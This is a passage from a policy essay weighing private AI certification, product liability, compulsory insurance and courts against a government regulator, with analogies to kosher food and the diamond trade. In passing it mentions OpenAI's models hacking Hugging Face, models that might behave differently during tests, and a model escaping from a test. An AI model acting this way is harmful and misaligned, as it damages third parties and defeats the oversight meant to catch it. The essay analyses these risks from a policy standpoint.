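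| Hadfield and Clark | Private regulators the companies choose | Compulsory purchase, licences and targets |
| Ball | Private certifiers the companies choose | Authorisation, and protection from some lawsuits |
| Cato Institute | Specialised private evaluators | A supervising agency for each, and a minimum standard |

Only the Joint Commitment could work without courts or an agency, and it has no means of enforcement. The proposals by Hadfield and Clark and by the Cato Institute are forms of supervised self-regulation, with several private bodies instead of one.

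### Hidden quality and harm to bystanders

A business that buys access to an AI model soon learns whether it writes good software, but can't easily find out whether it would help a stranger make a biological weapon or whether it behaves differently during a test. Certification could supply this information, as it does for kosher food, but only if customers want a strict certifier. Observant Jews do, but many AI customers might prefer a lax one, because safeguards sometimes block harmless requests and a missing safeguard usually harms someone else.

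Bystanders cannot take their business elsewhere. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face's own choice of AI supplier made no difference. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had the same weakness with pollution.

Lytton says private certifiers are unlikely to adopt standards that cost more than they are worth, since no industry would pay for them. That is an advantage when the benefits go to customers. But an industry also has little reason to pay for a standard that mainly benefits bystanders, however large the benefits.

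A libertarian could answer that private parties other than customers can enforce rules. In the diamond trade, the De Beers cartel controlled at least 80% of the world's rough diamonds, and it let new trading centres know that they would get a steady supply only if they set up exchanges and arbitration. Suppliers of AI chips and computing power could likewise refuse to serve a developer without a safety certificate, which would be a severe penalty and needs no regulator. However, a supplier that refuses loses the sale, and several suppliers that refuse together might face an antitrust case. De Beers could also insist on its conditions only because it had hardly any competition, and it is odd for a libertarian argument to depend on that.

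Large business customers could also require outside testing in their contracts. They would have a reason to check that it happened, since a model that leaks their data or attacks their suppliers would cost them money. This might work well for ordinary security failures, but it would do less about a danger that no single customer expects to suffer from.

### Liability instead of a regulator

Product liability makes companies pay for harm to bystanders without anyone having to approve a model in advance. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and can use its own knowledge to choose the cheapest method. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage. A company liable for all of it expects to lose $10 million a year, so it will buy any fix that costs less than that.

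The European Union is about to make such claims easier. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Constantin presents this as the choice Sacks recommends, but the EU also has a regulator for AI models.

Liability works less well when the damage is more than a company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, and a safety programme costing $1 billion a year would remove the risk. The programme would prevent an expected $5 billion of damage a year, so it is worth having. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss without the programme is only $500 million a year. It saves money by skipping the programme.

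Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay "judgment-proof". The diamond club guards against this by making members personally liable for awards against their companies and requiring bankrupt members to repay all their debts to the trade. A similar rule for AI might put the fortunes of founders and large investors at risk. That would make them more careful, but their combined wealth could still fall far short of $5 trillion.

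Compulsory insurance is a more promising idea, because insurers would inspect AI companies for the same reason that fire insurers paid for UL. But someone has to make the insurance compulsory and decide how much coverage is enough. Insurers, too, can owe more than they are able to pay, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in setting prices.

Victims also have to prove what caused the harm. That could be hard if a criminal used several models to plan an attack, or if the company's records are the only evidence of what a model did. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still show that the product caused the damage.

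Ball's proposal would weaken liability to attract companies to certification. Protection from lawsuits is worth most to the companies that expect the most lawsuits, so the scheme could suffer the same adverse selection as Responsible Care. This might still benefit the public if certifiers were strict, since they would make the most dangerous companies safer. If certifiers were lax, the public would lose the deterrent effect of lawsuits and get little in return. Sacks's objection to replacing liability with approval also applies here, even though a private body would do the approving.

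### The backstop as a concentration of power

Libertarians reply that giving officials the power to block AI models may be more dangerous than the models themselves. An official could use that power to block a model because its maker criticised the president, or release one in return for a favour. The export controls on Fable 5, which ended after private bargaining, show how much discretion officials already have. A single regulator's mistake can also affect the whole industry, whereas competing evaluators might expose each other's errors.

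Companies can also misuse the backstop. The *Washington Examiner* once published an argument for abolishing self-regulatory organizations as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". In the same newspaper's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer takes a milder view but worries that an AI body would begin with only a few members, who could set its rules to keep newcomers out.

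Libertarians also argue that real markets should be compared with real regulators, including those that are captured, underfunded or inattentive, rather than with ideal ones. New York's sixteen kosher inspectors were too few to police 18,000 businesses. The SEC had the power to stop both the Nasdaq dealers and Bernard Madoff but was slow to use it.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is more worried about the companies' power. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he focuses on ensuring that their decisions serve the public interest. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal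 oversight behind it.

Wheeler's side is more convincing on this point. Power over AI will be concentrated even if the government does nothing, because only a few companies can build the most capable models. The diamond club's treatment of Rapaport shows that a private body can also abuse its position. The government restricted Fable 5 without any standing AI regulator, so declining to create one doesn't remove the danger of arbitrary intervention. A law with published standards, deadlines and appeals would give officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

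The libertarian objection is still a good reason to limit what a backstop can do. The Cato Institute's plan would set deadlines for agency decisions and name a court to review any order that keeps a company out of the market. Hoefer would let private experts test models but leave the final decision to the government, and would end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. An expiry date would force lawmakers to look at the evidence, but companies could also try to wait until the scheme expired.

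### Do courts count as a backstop?

Much of this dispute depends on whether a court counts as a state backstop. A court can award damages and order a company to hand over its records. It also depends less on political will than an agency does, because a victim can sue whether or not the president approves. This is a considerable advantage in a country whose government is reluctant to regulate AI.

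However, a court normally waits for someone to sue. If a model escapes from a test and does no damage, there may be nobody with a claim, and outsiders may never hear of it. A regulator with inspectors can investigate the near miss and order a change before the next one. Courts can sometimes forbid conduct that is about to cause harm, but only if somebody discovers the danger and brings them evidence. Courts are a reasonable backstop when the victim is identifiable, the cause is provable and the company can pay, but a poor one for a rare catastrophe.

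If courts count as a backstop, both the diamond trade and kosher food have one, and most libertarians are arguing for a different backstop rather than none. If only regulators count, the diamond trade is a real exception to the claim that industry bodies need a backstop. The threat of a lawsuit can influence dealers even when they almost never go to court, but a court that took three years and left the seller out of pocket can't have frightened many of them. Dealers probably complied mainly to protect their reputations.

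One can apply the same test to a new AI scheme by asking what happens to a victim's right to sue. Sacks would keep that right and add nothing. Ball would trade part of this backstop for another, certification, which is worthwhile only if the government supervises the certifiers closely.
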